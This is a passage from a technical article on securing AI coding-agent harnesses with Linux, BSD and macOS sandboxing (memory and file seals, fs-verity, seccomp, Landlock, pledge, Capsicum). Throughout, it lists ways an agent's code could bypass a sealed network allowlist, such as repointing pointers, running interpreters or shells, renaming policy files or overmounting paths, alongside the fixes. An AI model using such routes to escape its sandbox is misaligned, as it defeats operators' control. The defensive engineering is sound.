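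Brauner still wanted finer control over ptrace. He agreed that general-purpose systems would not block its write requests, but thought that stricter systems could, with an audited debugging mode for lifting the restriction when necessary. A system call filter can't offer such a mode because its rules can't adapt this way. He also found the kernel's existing check on tracing too coarse, because many different operations use it and a security module can't tell which one triggered the check.

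Brauner had also suggested that the kernel call the new hook for every forced write through the memory file and tell the security module the reason. Horn reworked the hook along these lines in a later version, although SELinux still restricts only processes that opened their own memory. That version was in automated testing in early September 2026, and it is unclear whether Linux has merged the patches.

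The result matters less for a coding agent on an ordinary Linux server than for Android, because the server's operator can already choose "ptrace" or "never" and block tracing.

### What remains open when the bytes are fixed

Suppose the operator has blocked forced writes, tracing and userfaultfd, and the harness has sealed the policy page correctly. No code in the process can now change the page, its permissions or its address. But if the agent's Python code runs in the same process, as it does in some harnesses, it still has several ways to reach a host that isn't on the list.

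The agent's code can still create new memory, such as another page with a longer list. The harness probably finds its list through a pointer, and if that pointer is in writable memory, the code can point it at the new page. Every later lookup then reads the new list, even though the sealed one is unchanged. The harness's author can close this gap by keeping the pointer in sealed, read-only memory too.

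The code can also start a new program, such as a shell command, which runs without the page or its seal. Or the code can bypass the page and request a connection directly from the kernel. The kernel doesn't check the policy page, so it grants the request if the process is allowed to open connections.

Moving the pointer into sealed memory does not fix the other two. They depend on which code runs in the process, so the next question is whether an operator can restrict that code.

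### Rules against writable code

Operating systems have long used a rule called write-xor-execute, which lets a memory page be writable or executable but never both. A stricter form also prevents a page from being writable first and executable later. If this stricter form holds without exceptions, all the machine code in a process comes from files that the system loaded as code.

systemd, which starts background services on most Linux distributions, offers the rule as an option named MemoryDenyWriteExecute. Gouly (2023), in *mm*, describes how systemd implemented it with a seccomp filter, a small program that the kernel runs on each system call. The filter has access to the current call but no record of earlier ones, so it can't check whether a page was ever writable. It therefore blocks every mprotect call that would make a page executable.

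That caused a problem on Arm processors with Branch Target Identification, a feature that restricts where a program's jumps may land. To turn it on for a page of code, the loader calls mprotect and asks for the page to remain executable with the extra protection added. The filter also refused these calls, which prevented the loader from turning the feature on this way. The loader could get around this for shared libraries by mapping them again, but not for the main program, because it didn't have that program's file open.

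Gouly and Marinas (2023), in *mm*, moved the rule into the kernel, which knows the current permissions of every mapping. A process turns it on with a request named PR_SET_MDWE. From then on, the kernel handles requests as follows:

- It refuses to create a mapping that is both writable and executable.
- It refuses to make a mapping executable if it isn't executable already. A program therefore can't write code to a page, make the page read-only and then make it executable.
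- It allows changes to a mapping that is already executable and stays so without becoming writable, including the extra protection on Arm.

Once the rule is on, no process can turn it off, and a request to do so fails with EPERM. A forked child inherits the rule. Unlike a seal, the rule also survives exec, because the patch adds its flag to those that a process's new memory inherits from the old. The reviewer David Hildenbrand asked whether the kernel could instead mark pages at creation as never executable. Catalin Marinas replied that a simple version of this would block the Arm feature again, and that the patch was meant to be close to a drop-in replacement for systemd's filter.

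SELinux has a similar control, the execmem permission. According to Horn, the permission is meant to stop processes without it from creating executable anonymous pages, which are pages not backed by a file. Unlike PR_SET_MDWE, an SELinux policy can also limit which files a process loads code from. Android's policy does this for several system processes.

All of these rules depend on controlling forced writes. A page of program code is executable and read-only, which satisfies write-xor-execute. If the kernel forces a write to that page, the new instructions are executable immediately, without the program making any request that PR_SET_MDWE would refuse. Project Zero got around execmem on the Pixel this way.

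The other limitation is that an agent that can write files can compile a program, save it and run it without ever having a page that was both writable and executable. PR_SET_MDWE permits new mappings that are readable and executable from the start, because every program needs them to load its own code and libraries. The operator can prevent the kernel from starting programs in folders where the agent may write, but this often stops a coding agent from doing its job, since compiling and running new programs is a large part of its work.

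### Why an interpreter needs no new code

An agent that can't create new machine code can still run new programs if it has an interpreter such as Python. Suppose a model writes a short Python script that connects to a host missing from the policy page. The interpreter translates the script into bytecode, a compact series of instructions for the interpreter rather than the processor. It keeps both the script and the bytecode in ordinary memory, which needs no execute permission.

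A loop in the interpreter's machine code then reads the bytecode one instruction at a time and calls a matching function for each. When it reaches the instruction that opens the connection, it calls networking code that came with Python, which makes the system call. The processor has run only machine code from the interpreter and its libraries, all of which the system loaded from approved files.

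Write-xor-execute doesn't stop an interpreter from running a script, because no page's permissions change. Scripts, including shell scripts, are data to the processor, just as the text of a document is. The rule controls who supplies the machine code, but an interpreter lets anyone who supplies data decide what the existing machine code does. Sealing the interpreter's code doesn't change this, since the script doesn't need to alter that code.

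Some interpreters, such as V8 and Julia, produce machine code to run programs faster. Write-xor-execute can block this, although a plain interpreter will still run the same programs, but more slowly.

When someone starts a script directly, the kernel checks whether the file has execute permission. But when someone passes the script to Python, the kernel only checks whether Python can read it. Linux 6.14, released in March 2025, added an option to the execveat call, AT_EXECVE_CHECK, that lets an interpreter check whether the kernel would allow the file to be executed, without running it.

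Two flags on a process specify which code its interpreters should refuse to run. With SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE set, they should run a script file only if the kernel allows it. With SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE set, they should reject code that arrives on the command line or from the keyboard. An operator can lock both flags so that the process and its descendants can't clear them.

The kernel can't enforce either mark on scripts because it can't identify which of the files that a program reads contain instructions. The checks work only if every interpreter on the system performs them and follows the result. Here, an interpreter is any program whose input can make it take arbitrary actions. An agent that can bring its own interpreter can bring one that skips the checks. To prevent this, the operator has to approve every executable file on the system, which can be practical for a device with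 a fixed set of programs but is much harder for a machine on which an agent develops software. If a harness passes the model's code straight to its built-in Python interpreter, there may also be no script file to check.

### Why sealing cannot bind an arbitrary-code attacker

The argument is easiest to see with the policy page, for an agent that runs its own code in the process that holds the page:

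1. A seal, together with controls on forced writes, keeps the page and its contents fixed for as long as the process runs the same program.
2. The page limits connections only if the code that opens a connection reads the page first and obeys it.
3. The agent chooses which instructions run in the process. Write-xor-execute does not take this choice away if the process includes an interpreter.
4. The agent can therefore run instructions that open a connection without reading the page.
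5. The kernel decides whether to open the connection by checking the process's permissions, and sealing memory doesn't change them.
6. So the agent can open any connection that it could have opened without the seal.

Step 3 does not hold for an agent that can use only a few fixed tools. Like a memory-corruption attacker, such an agent would first have to find a bug in one of the tools, and a sealed page is then a real obstacle. For an agent with a shell or an interpreter, the operator has to change step 5 so that the kernel refuses the connection or the process can reach the network only through a program the agent doesn't control.

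## Fixing the contents of files and shared memory

mseal seals only one process's mapping, so another process can still change the bytes of a mapped shared file. Linux can also seal the file itself, and that seal applies to every process that opens or maps the file, including programs the agent starts later.

### Sealing a memory file

Only memory files accept these seals. A program creates a memory file with the memfd_create call and refers to it through a file descriptor, a number that stands for an open file. The memory file behaves like an ordinary file but exists only in RAM, and the kernel releases it once nothing refers to it, according to the Linux manual page *memfd_create(2)*.

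The kernel keeps one record, called an inode, for each file. The manual page *F_GET_SEALS(2const)* describes seals as a property of the inode, so every descriptor for the file has the same seals. As with mseal, no process can remove a seal.

| Seal | What the kernel refuses afterwards | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Writing to the file and creating shared, writable mappings of it | Changing the file's size |
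| Grow | Making the file longer | Making it shorter |
| Shrink | Making the file shorter | Making it longer |
| Seal | Adding more seals | Anything the existing seals allow |
| Future write | Writing to the file and creating new writable mappings of it | Writing through shared mappings that already exist |

The kernel source in Tangled's *Linux kernel mirror (for testing)* also lists F_SEAL_EXEC, which concerns execute permission and so doesn't matter for a page of host names.

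To put the policy page in a sealed memory file, the harness takes these steps:

1. It calls memfd_create with a flag that allows sealing. Without the flag, the kernel creates the file with the "seal" seal already set, and nobody can add the others.
2. It sets the file's size to 4,096 bytes, makes a shared, writable mapping of it and writes the host list there.
3. It removes the mapping.
4. It adds the write, grow, shrink and seal marks in one call.
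5. It passes the descriptor to the tool process, either through a Unix socket (a channel between processes on one machine) or by inheritance when it starts that process.

The tool process can then ask the kernel which seals the file has, and map it for reading.

The write seal doesn't protect the file's length, so it needs the two size seals as well. If a process shortens the file, a program that reads the missing part of its mapping receives a SIGBUS signal, which usually ends the program. If a process shortens the file and then lengthens it again, the restored part contains zeros, which erases the list without a write.

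According to the manual, sealing is normally unnecessary when one process forks another, because both run under the same user ID and so trust each other. This assumption fails for a tool process, which often runs untrusted code under the harness's user ID.

### Why the order of the steps matters

If the harness skips step 3, its request for the write seal fails with the error EBUSY. The kernel can enforce the seal when a process makes a system call, such as one to write to the file or map it. But a process that already has a writable mapping can change the bytes without a system call, because its page table lets the processor write to them directly. If the kernel accepted the seal while such a mapping existed, the file could keep changing after the kernel had reported it sealed.

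FreeBSD developers discussed the same problem when they added this interface. One of them wrote that a change becoming visible after a successful sealing call might be a security hole, so the kernel must wait for the conflicting write to finish, cancel it or refuse the seal. Linux refuses the seal if there is a writable shared mapping, and discards writes a program has queued for the kernel to perform in the background.

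A writable mapping in any process can block sealing, so an agent that obtained the descriptor early could keep such a mapping and prevent the harness from ever sealing the page. The harness should add the seals before the tool process can reach the file, and should not start that process if sealing fails.

The future-write seal, added in Linux 5.1, doesn't have this restriction. In a draft of the manual text, Fernandes describes it as useful when a program has to keep its existing writable mappings but prevent further writes. A harness could use it to keep updating the host list during a session while the tool process can only read it.

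If the harness creates the tool process with fork, the child inherits the writable mapping, and the future-write seal still permits writes through it. The child loses the mapping when it calls exec to run a shell command, but if it runs the model's Python code without calling exec, that code can rewrite the list. The harness can prevent this by unmapping the page in the child before any of the model's code runs, or by using the full write seal.

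### Private copies and the process that enforces the list

The write seal still allows writable private mappings. Suppose the sealed list is in physical page 812, and the agent's code makes a private mapping of it and changes one host name. At the first write, the kernel copies the 4,096 bytes to another page, say 930, and points the tool process's page table there. The agent's code now reads the altered list on page 930, while every other process still reads the original on page 812. A forced write to a private mapping also changes only the copy.

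So the tool process can read the original list but can't alter it. As with a sealed mapping, the list restricts connections only if a separate process enforces it and the kernel blocks direct connections. The harness can give the descriptor to a proxy, which makes connections for other programs and checks each requested host against the list.

If only the proxy needs the list, it can keep the list in its own memory without sharing or sealing it. Sealing is useful when the tool process also has to read the list, perhaps so that the agent's code can check whether a host is allowed before trying it.

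The proxy should receive its descriptor directly from the harness. A memory file's name is only for debugging, and several files can have the same name. An agent could create a second file with the same name, a longer list and all four seals. The seals would prevent anyone from changing this list, but would not show who wrote it.

Seals can also protect the harness when it receives data from the tool process. If the tool process places a request in shared memory, the agent could change it after the harness checks it but before the harness carries it out, a flaw known as time-of-check to time-of-use. Programs usually avoid this by copying the data before checking it. With a memory file, the harness can instead confirm that the write and shrink seals are set, then check and use the request in place.

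### Read-only mounts

A memory file doesn't survive a restart, so the harness has to rebuild the policy page from a file on disk. The operator can protect that file in several ways.

A file system organises the files on a disk, and Linux attaches it to a directory by mounting it. According to *mount(2)*, processes can write to the files only if neither the file system nor the mount is read-only, so one mount can be read-only while others stay writable. Suppose the operator keeps the list in /srv/policy on the host and shows it as /policy in the agent's container through a bind mount, which makes an existing directory visible at a second path. If only the bind mount is read-only, the agent can't change the list through /policy, but the operator can still update it through /srv/policy. The protection fails if the agent can reach a writable path to the same files.

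The mount call that creates a bind mount ignores the read-only flag, so a program must make a second call to apply it. If the directory contains other mounts, the program must make those read-only too. The newer *mount_setattr(2)* call, available since Linux 5.12, can change a whole tree of mounts at once. It fails with EBUSY if any process still has a file on the mount open for writing.

Changing a mount requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, one of the capabilities into which Linux divides root's privileges. A process can gain this capability within a limited scope by creating a user namespace, which has its own user IDs and its own root, along with a mount namespace, which has its own set of mounts. To stop the new root user from making the policy directory writable again, the kernel locks the read-only flag on the mounts it copies into the new mount namespace, and any attempt to clear the flag from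 inside fails with EPERM. A process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN on the host isn't subject to this lock.

### The immutable attribute

An operator can also make a single file immutable with the `chattr` command. Nobody can then open the file for writing, delete it, rename it or create another link to it (*chattr(1)*). The restriction applies even to the superuser (*ioctl_iflags(2)*).

However, the superuser, or any process with the capability CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE, can clear the attribute and then change the file. The attribute therefore protects the file from an agent that runs as an ordinary user, but gives almost no protection if the agent has this capability. The attribute stays set after a restart because the file system stores it on disk.

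A program that already has a file open for writing, such as a tool process, can keep writing to it after the operator sets the immutable attribute, and the kernel doesn't return an EBUSY error to warn of this. The operator should therefore set the attribute before starting the agent.

### Checking data against a hash tree

Mounts and attributes control requests that go through the running kernel, so they can't detect changes made to the disk by other means, such as from another machine. Linux's fs-verity detects such changes in individual files, and dm-verity detects them in a whole disk partition or similar device. Both check the data against cryptographic hashes, which are short values (here 32 bytes) computed from data of any length. Nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash.

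A hash tree makes it possible to check a file one block at a time. With a single hash for the entire file, a program would have to read the whole file before using any part of it. For a 1 GiB file, the kernel builds the tree over 262,144 blocks of 4,096 bytes each. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so a 4,096-byte hash block holds 128 hashes, and each level of the tree is 128 times smaller than the one below it.

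| Level | Calculation | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,073,741,824 / 4,096 | 262,144 |
| Hashes of the data blocks | 262,144 / 128 | 2,048 |
| Hashes of those hash blocks | 2,048 / 128 | 16 |
| Top block, with 16 hashes and zeros in the remaining space | 16 / 128, rounded up | 1 |

The hash of the top block is the root hash. The tree has 2,065 hash blocks, which take up about 8 MiB, less than one per cent of the file's size. The example in the kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page sets up a device the same size as the file.

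Suppose someone changes one byte in data block 200,000, counting from zero. The original hash of that block is in block 1,562 of the level above, at position 64. When a program next reads the data block from the disk, the kernel computes its hash and finds that it doesn't match the original. With fs-verity, an ordinary read then fails with the error EIO, and a read through a memory mapping triggers SIGBUS. The program can still read the other 262,143 blocks.

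An attacker who can write to the disk might also replace the stored hash. But this changes hash block 1,562, so it no longer matches its own hash, which is stored in block 12 of the next level. Correcting that hash changes block 12, which then needs a new hash in the top block, and changing the top block changes the root hash. The attack therefore fails if the kernel checks the top block against a root hash that the attacker can't change.

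dm-verity checks data against its hash tree only when the kernel reads the data from the disk. The kernel then keeps recently used data in memory, and the hash tree won't reveal a change made to that copy through a kernel flaw. Operators can also weaken dm-verity through its options. With one option, it checks each data block only the first time the kernel reads it from the disk, so it misses later tampering on a running system. With another, it logs the corruption but still lets programs read the corrupted blocks.

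To protect a file with fs-verity, a program with write permission for the file has the kernel build the tree. This fails if any process has the file open for writing. Once the tree exists, nobody can open the file for writing, whatever its ordinary permissions. According to Debian's *fsverity.rst*, a copy of the kernel's documentation, nobody can clear a file's fs-verity mark on ext4, a common Linux file system.

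fs-verity identifies a file by its digest, a hash of a small record that includes the root hash and the file's size. The size is needed because two different files can have the same root hash. A 4,096-byte file needs no tree, so its root hash is the hash of its one block. If that block were identical to the top block of the 1 GiB file's tree in the example, the two files would have the same root hash, but their digests would differ because their sizes differ.

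### Replacing the file or redirecting its path

Even if a file is sealed or hashed, a program may open a different file in its place. On Linux, anyone with write permission on a directory can ordinarily delete or rename the files in it. An agent that can't change policy.txt may therefore be able to rename it and put a new policy.txt in its place. fs-verity allows this because its developers chose not to set the immutable attribute on verified files, so that people could still rename and delete them.

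An attacker can swap in a file that fs-verity doesn't protect, so the documentation says a trusted program has to check the file's digest and reject any file without one. The harness must compare the digest with an expected value or check the operator's signature on it. Checking only that fs-verity is on isn't enough, because the agent can turn it on for a file it wrote itself. The harness should also read the list through the same descriptor it used for the check, because the agent may replace the file before the harness opens the path a second time.

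The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture can require files to have valid signatures, and its Integrity Policy Enforcement security module can allow operations such as execution only for files with approved digests or signatures. The signature feature built into fs-verity doesn't require files to use fs-verity, so on its own it doesn't prevent file substitution.

A signature check alone accepts every list the operator has ever signed, including an old one with a host that the operator has since removed. The harness can reject old lists by also requiring a minimum version number, stored where the agent can't change it.

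The directory containing the list needs protection as well. The immutable attribute stops an agent from renaming the list, but not from renaming the directory and creating a new one with the old name. An append-only attribute on a directory prevents anyone from removing or renaming the files in it, as Arch Linux's *FS_IOC_GETFLAGS, FS_IOC_SETFLAGS* describes, but still allows them to add files. The operator has to protect every directory on the path that the agent could otherwise rename.

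Mounts can redirect a path too. As *mount_namespaces(7)* explains, a process with root rights in its own namespace can't make a locked mount writable, but it can place another mount on top of it. Processes in that namespace then see different contents at the path, while processes elsewhere still see the original. The harness and the proxy should therefore run outside the agent's namespace and open the list there. According to the manual, a process can also rename or delete a directory that is a mount point only in another namespace, which removes the mount there. The agent must therefore also be unable to rename or delete the directory under a read-only mount.

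The harness doesn't need fs-verity for a list of only 4,096 bytes. It can copy the list into a memory file, seal that file, and check the operator's signature on the sealed bytes before passing them to the proxy. The harness program and the public key that verifies the signature can be on a dm-verity partition. The machine must get that partition's root hash from a source the agent can't alter, such as a startup process that verifies each stage before running it. If the operator changes the list only when releasing a new system image, the list can go on the same partition, and the harness doesn't have to check a separate signature.

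## Process restrictions that cannot be undone

When a process opens a connection, the kernel checks the process's permissions, not the policy page. For the kernel to refuse the connection, the harness therefore has to give up the permission before any of the agent's code runs.

Unix administrators traditionally set such limits by creating a separate user account for each service. Emilua's *Software sandboxing* (2025), a post from a software project's blog, instead starts from a 2009 talk by Julien Tinnes and Chris Evans, who defined sandboxing as the ability to restrict a process's privileges from within a program and without administrative authority. The program gives up some of its rights, and the kernel prevents it from regaining them.

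An irrevocable restriction is a limit on a process that neither the process nor its descendants can lift. The process can add further limits, but the kernel has no call that removes them. A forked child starts with its parent's limits, and on Linux they also survive exec, unlike a memory seal. The harness can therefore restrict a process and start a shell in it, and every program the agent runs from that shell, including any it downloads or compiles, will have the same limits. The limits last until those processes exit, so the harness has to apply them again to each new shell.

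These restrictions are suited to defending against an attacker who can run arbitrary code, because they apply to requests to the kernel no matter which program makes them. They depend on the kernel having no flaws that would let the agent take it over.

### Starting privileged programs with no_new_privs

Calling exec can give a process more rights. A common example is sudo, which runs commands as the administrator. Its file belongs to root and has the setuid bit set, so the kernel runs it with root's user ID no matter who starts it. Executable files can also grant capabilities such as CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

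Once a process sets the no_new_privs bit, available since Linux 3.5, exec can't give it the power to do anything it couldn't have done without exec, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*. If an agent's shell runs sudo, the program still starts, but it runs under the agent's own user ID and so can't give the agent root access. Child processes inherit the bit, exec preserves it, and no process can clear it.

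Linux needs the no_new_privs bit because other restrictions, such as system call filters, also survive exec. Suppose an ordinary user could impose a filter on a setuid program. The filter could block the program's request to give up root's user ID but report success. The program would then keep running as root while behaving as if it were an ordinary user. The kernel therefore accepts filters from unprivileged processes only after they have set the bit.

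The no_new_privs bit doesn't remove any privileges a process already has. A process running as root remains root and can still change its user ID with the setuid call. The Linux kernel documentation also warns that some security modules that apply tighter rules when a particular program starts may fail to do so under no_new_privs. An operator who relies on such rules should check that they still take effect.

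### Filtering system calls with seccomp

The kernel runs a process's seccomp filter before each system call and passes the filter a 64-byte record:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The number of the system call |
| 4–7 | The processor architecture, which determines what the number means |
| 8–15 | The address of the instruction that made the call |
| 16–63 | Six arguments of 8 bytes each |

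The filter can compare these values and jump forward, but it can't loop, so it always finishes. It returns the action the kernel should take.

For example, a filter can stop a harness's shell from creating internet sockets. On a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, the call that creates a socket has the number 41, and its first argument is 1 for a socket between local processes, 2 for IPv4 and 10 for IPv6. The filter checks the architecture and then the number. If the number is 41, it returns an error unless the first argument is 1. The filter needs the architecture check because the same kernel usually also accepts calls in the older 32-bit form, where 41 means copying a file descriptor and other numbers create sockets. The simplest safe choice is to kill any process that makes a call using an unexpected architecture.

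If a process has several filters, the kernel runs all of them on each system call and takes the strictest action that any of them returns. From strictest to most lenient, the actions are to kill the process, kill the thread, send a signal, return an error, ask a supervising process, notify a debugger, allow the call and log it, or just allow it. If a container's filter returns an error for ptrace and the harness's filter allows it, the agent gets the error, even if it later adds a filter that allows everything.

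A filter can't read memory, so it can't enforce the policy page. To connect to a host, a program passes the kernel a socket descriptor, a pointer to the memory holding the destination, and the length of that memory. The filter receives the pointer's value, such as 409,600, but not the destination stored there. Programs also pass file names as pointers, so the filter can't read those either.

The check would still be unsafe if the filter followed the pointer, because another thread in the process could change the destination after the filter approved it and before the kernel read it. This is another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The developers avoided it by restricting filters to the values in the record.

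Two Linux calls, clone and the newer clone3, let a program set detailed options for a process it creates. A filter can check the options of clone because they are an ordinary argument, but clone3 takes a pointer to its options, and the filter cannot read the memory the pointer refers to. Some container software therefore reports clone3 as missing so that programs fall back on clone.

A filter can also send a call to a supervising process, which can read the caller's memory. If the supervisor approves the call and tells the kernel to proceed, the kernel reads the memory again, and its contents may have changed since the supervisor checked them. To avoid this race, the supervisor has to copy the destination, open the connection itself and pass the socket to the agent's process.

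### Rules about files and ports with Landlock

Landlock is a Linux security module that ordinary programs can use to restrict themselves. It can base decisions on file names because its checks come later than seccomp's, after the kernel has copied the name and found the file. Landlock therefore checks the file that the kernel is about to use.

A process creates a ruleset, which lists the kinds of action it handles, such as writing to files or connecting over TCP. It then adds rules that allow some of those actions in a particular directory or on a particular port. Landlock refuses any listed action that no rule allows. It generally leaves unlisted actions alone, so a ruleset that handles only writing does not affect reading. Mickaël Salaün, who maintains Landlock, explains in *Landlock* (2026) that explicit lists prevent a system update from making an existing sandbox stricter and breaking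 applications.

Each Landlock ruleset that a process enforces adds a layer. An action has to pass every layer as well as the kernel's other checks, such as ordinary file permissions. The text that accompanied Landlock when Torvalds merged it in 2021 describes the result as the intersection of the process's current constraints and those in the new ruleset. A process can have at most 16 layers, and adding another fails with the error E2BIG.

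New threads and child processes inherit the layers, but existing threads do not. If a harness restricts only one thread of a running program, the others keep their rights, and because threads in one process share memory, the restriction protects very little. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1*, describes a change that lets a program restrict all its threads at once. On older kernels, the harness should restrict itself before creating threads or do so in a newly forked child, which has only one thread.

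Landlock also restricts debugging, so a restricted process can trace another only if all its Landlock layers apply to the target too. An agent's shell therefore can't trace a harness or proxy running outside its restrictions, or write to their memory through /proc, even when they all have the same user ID. The kernel's "ptrace" setting for forced writes still lets a tracer write to read-only memory, and Landlock's restriction closes that gap.

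Programs can ask the kernel for the number of its Landlock interface version, or ABI. The first had only file rules, and later versions added the following:

| ABI | Linux version | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and removing files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Moving and linking files between directories |
| 3 | 6.2 | Shortening files |
| 4 | 6.7 | Listening and connecting over TCP, by port |
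| 5 | 6.10 | Device-specific commands |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals, and local sockets that have no file name |
| 7 | 6.15 | Control over which refusals the kernel logs |
| 8 | 7.0 | Restricting all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Local sockets that have a file name |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP, by port |
| 11 | 7.3 | Setting no_new_privs together with the ruleset |
| 12 | Probably 7.4 | Capabilities and namespaces |

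Konstantin Meskhidze contributed Landlock's first network rules, according to Salaün (2023), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock updates for v6.7*. In June 2026, Salaün still listed rules only for files and network ports. The documentation for ABI 12 dates from October, and TecAdmin expects the stable release of Linux 7.4 around 20 December, according to its *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026).

Even with no_new_privs set, an unprivileged process can create a user namespace and receive every capability inside it, which lets it reach kernel code that an ordinary process can't. Since ABI 12, a ruleset can refuse the new namespace, the use of the capabilities, or both. Salaün recommends handling the two together, because restricting only one leaves a way to reach more of the kernel.

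Landlock is also quite small, which matters because Anderson requires a reference monitor to be simple enough to analyse. According to Salaün (2026), *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, the tests cover 91.6 per cent of its 2,571 lines. It had 1,933 lines before the changes for Linux 7.0, so it grew by a third in about six months. However, Landlock works only if the rest of the kernel, which is far larger, calls its checks in the right places and does not corrupt its memory.

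### The same idea on OpenBSD, FreeBSD and macOS

On OpenBSD, a program calls pledge with a list of "promises", each naming a group of operations. For example, "rpath" covers reading files by name, "inet" covers internet sockets and "exec" covers starting other programs. Later calls can shorten the list but not lengthen it. If the program breaks a promise, the kernel normally kills it. The programmer doesn't have to write a filter or know which system calls each library makes, but can't choose anything finer than the groups, so a program that keeps "inet" may contact any host.

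Unveil restricts which files a program can see. The first call hides the whole file system except the path it names, and later calls can reveal more paths, each with its own rights to read, write, execute or create. The restriction therefore becomes irrevocable only when the program locks the list, either with a final call or by dropping the promise that permits further calls.

Pledge was mainly meant for programs written to declare what access they need, so its restrictions don't carry over through exec by default. Unless the parent has set separate promises for the next program, that program starts unrestricted by pledge. It also loses the parent's unveil restrictions, so it can see the whole file system. The hope, according to the OpenBSD manual, is that the new program will soon make its own pledge, but there is no reason to expect this of a shell under an agent's control. A harness on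 OpenBSD must set the promises for the next program before it calls exec, or refuse exec.

FreeBSD's Capsicum takes away names instead of adding rules about them. Watson, Anderson, Laurie and Kennaway (2010), in *Capsicum*, describe a "capability mode" that a process enters with one call and can't leave. In this mode it can't open a file by its full path, connect to a network address or refer to an arbitrary process by number. It can use only the descriptors it already has or receives later, and with a directory's descriptor it can open files beneath that directory. Each descriptor can also have its own list of permitted operations, which the process can reduce but not extend. (These descriptors are Capsicum's "capabilities", and have nothing to do with the pieces of root's privileges that Linux calls by that name.)

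The paper reports that Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, needed only about 100 lines of code to use Capsicum, because its parts already received their files from a central process. A shell is much harder to adapt because it finds every command and file by name, so it can hardly work in capability mode without a helper that opens things for it. Linux 7.3 added parts for a similar design. According to the Czech news report *Linuxové jádro 7.3 zlepšuje správu VRAM a zrychluje Btrfs* from Root.cz, the new file system failfs makes ordinary operations on paths fail. Together with a new call, fchroot, it lets a process work through descriptors it had already opened.

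Apple's mechanism is commonly called Seatbelt. A program loads a profile of rules that allow or deny operations, and the macOS kernel applies it to the process and its descendants. The rules can name paths and can deny a subdirectory of an allowed directory, which helps protect settings inside a project folder. Apple has deprecated the sandbox-exec command, which starts a program under a profile, and publishes no full reference for the profile language. A process that already has a profile generally cannot load a second one, so a build tool that tries to sandbox itself inside an agent's sandbox may fail.

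| Mechanism | What a process gives up | After exec |
|---|---|---|
| seccomp | System calls, judged by number and direct arguments | The filters remain |
| Landlock | Handled actions outside the allowed directories and ports | The layers remain |
| pledge | Groups of operations | Gone, unless the parent set promises for the next program |
| unveil | Sight of all files except the named paths | Gone, unless the parent set promises for the next program |
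| Capsicum | Files, processes and network addresses by global name | Capability mode remains, with descriptors not marked to close |
| Seatbelt | Operations that the profile denies | The profile remains |

Landlock, pledge, Seatbelt and Capsicum cannot enforce a list of host names. Landlock has rules for ports but not for hosts, pledge has only a broad promise for network access, and Seatbelt's address rules distinguish little more than the local machine from everything else. With Capsicum, a trusted process can connect to a permitted host and pass the socket to the restricted process, but the trusted process has to check the list itself. The policy page therefore still needs a proxy to enforce its list of hosts.

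### Starting a shell with one writable directory and no network

Suppose a harness on Linux wants to start a shell that may read and run any program, write only in the directory /work, and make no network connections. It could proceed in this order:

1. The harness asks for the Landlock version and stops if it is below 10, because earlier versions can't restrict UDP.
2. It forks. The child has a single thread, so the restrictions will apply to the whole process.
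3. The child closes all the descriptors it inherited except standard input, output and error, which lead to pipes that the harness controls.
4. It sets no_new_privs.
5. It creates a ruleset that handles all 17 of Landlock's file rights, all TCP and UDP rights, signals and local sockets without file names. It adds a rule that allows reading and executing everywhere, and another that allows writing, creating and removing files in /work. It adds no network rule.
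6. It enforces the ruleset and closes the ruleset's descriptor.
7. It loads a seccomp filter that refuses internet sockets, as well as ptrace and other calls the shell doesn't need.
8. It calls exec to start the shell.

If any step from 3 to 7 fails, the child exits without starting the shell.

The kernel requires no_new_privs before it accepts an unprivileged process's ruleset or filter, so step 4 has to come before both. The filter comes last because it might otherwise block a call that another step needs. With ABI 11 or later, the child can combine steps 4 and 6, and the kernel then sets no_new_privs only if it has enforced the ruleset. The child can also turn on PR_SET_MDWE here if nothing in the shell needs to generate machine code.

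Many scripts discard their output by writing to /dev/null, so the ruleset needs an extra rule for that file. It also needs to grant the right to move files between directories explicitly, because Landlock refuses it by default even when the ruleset doesn't handle it. The shell is allowed to read everything, including the user's passwords and keys. It has no network connection to send them over, but they may still reach the model in a command's output. To prevent that, an operator can also limit reads to listed directories.

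Once the shell is running, it can create /work/notes.txt but cannot change files in the user's home directory. It also cannot open a connection, because creating the socket fails. If the agent compiles its own program in /work and runs it, the same restrictions apply.

### Two layers as an intersection

Now suppose the agent's shell starts a test program that restricts itself further. Its ruleset handles only writing, and allows it in /work/out and /tmp. The process then has two Landlock layers:

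| Request | Harness's layer | Test program's layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in /work/out | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write in /work/src | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Write in /tmp | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Write to the policy file in /srv/policy | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Connect to port 443 over TCP | Refused | Not handled, so allowed | Refused |

Let A₁ be the set of requests that the harness's layer allows, A₂ the set that the test program's layer allows, and P the set that the kernel's other checks allow. A layer allows a request if at least one of its rules allows it or if the layer doesn't handle it. The process may make only the requests in all three sets, A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ P, so the test program can't regain a request missing from A₁, whatever it puts in A₂.

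An agent could add layers until it reached the limit of 16. The harness's layer would still apply, but programs started afterwards could not add their own sandbox. Programs that continue after failing to add one would run with fewer protections than their authors intended.

Landlock rules can only allow actions, not deny them, and a layer permits an action if any of its rules on the file's path allows it. If a rule allows writing in /work, no other rule in that layer can exclude /work/settings. The harness should keep its settings and policy file outside the writable directory. It can also put a read-only mount over the settings before it restricts the shell. Landlock doesn't let a process with file restrictions change mounts, so the shell can't remove it.

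### Descriptors opened before the restriction

The kernel usually checks permission to read or write when a process opens a file, and not again at each read or write. Suppose the harness has the policy file open for writing as descriptor 7 when it forks. If the child keeps the descriptor, it can rewrite the file, even though the ruleset would block it from opening the file again. Salaün states that Landlock's file rights do not apply to files opened before the restriction. A socket that the harness has already connected to a remote host creates a similar problem, because Landlock's TCP rights apply when a process connects.

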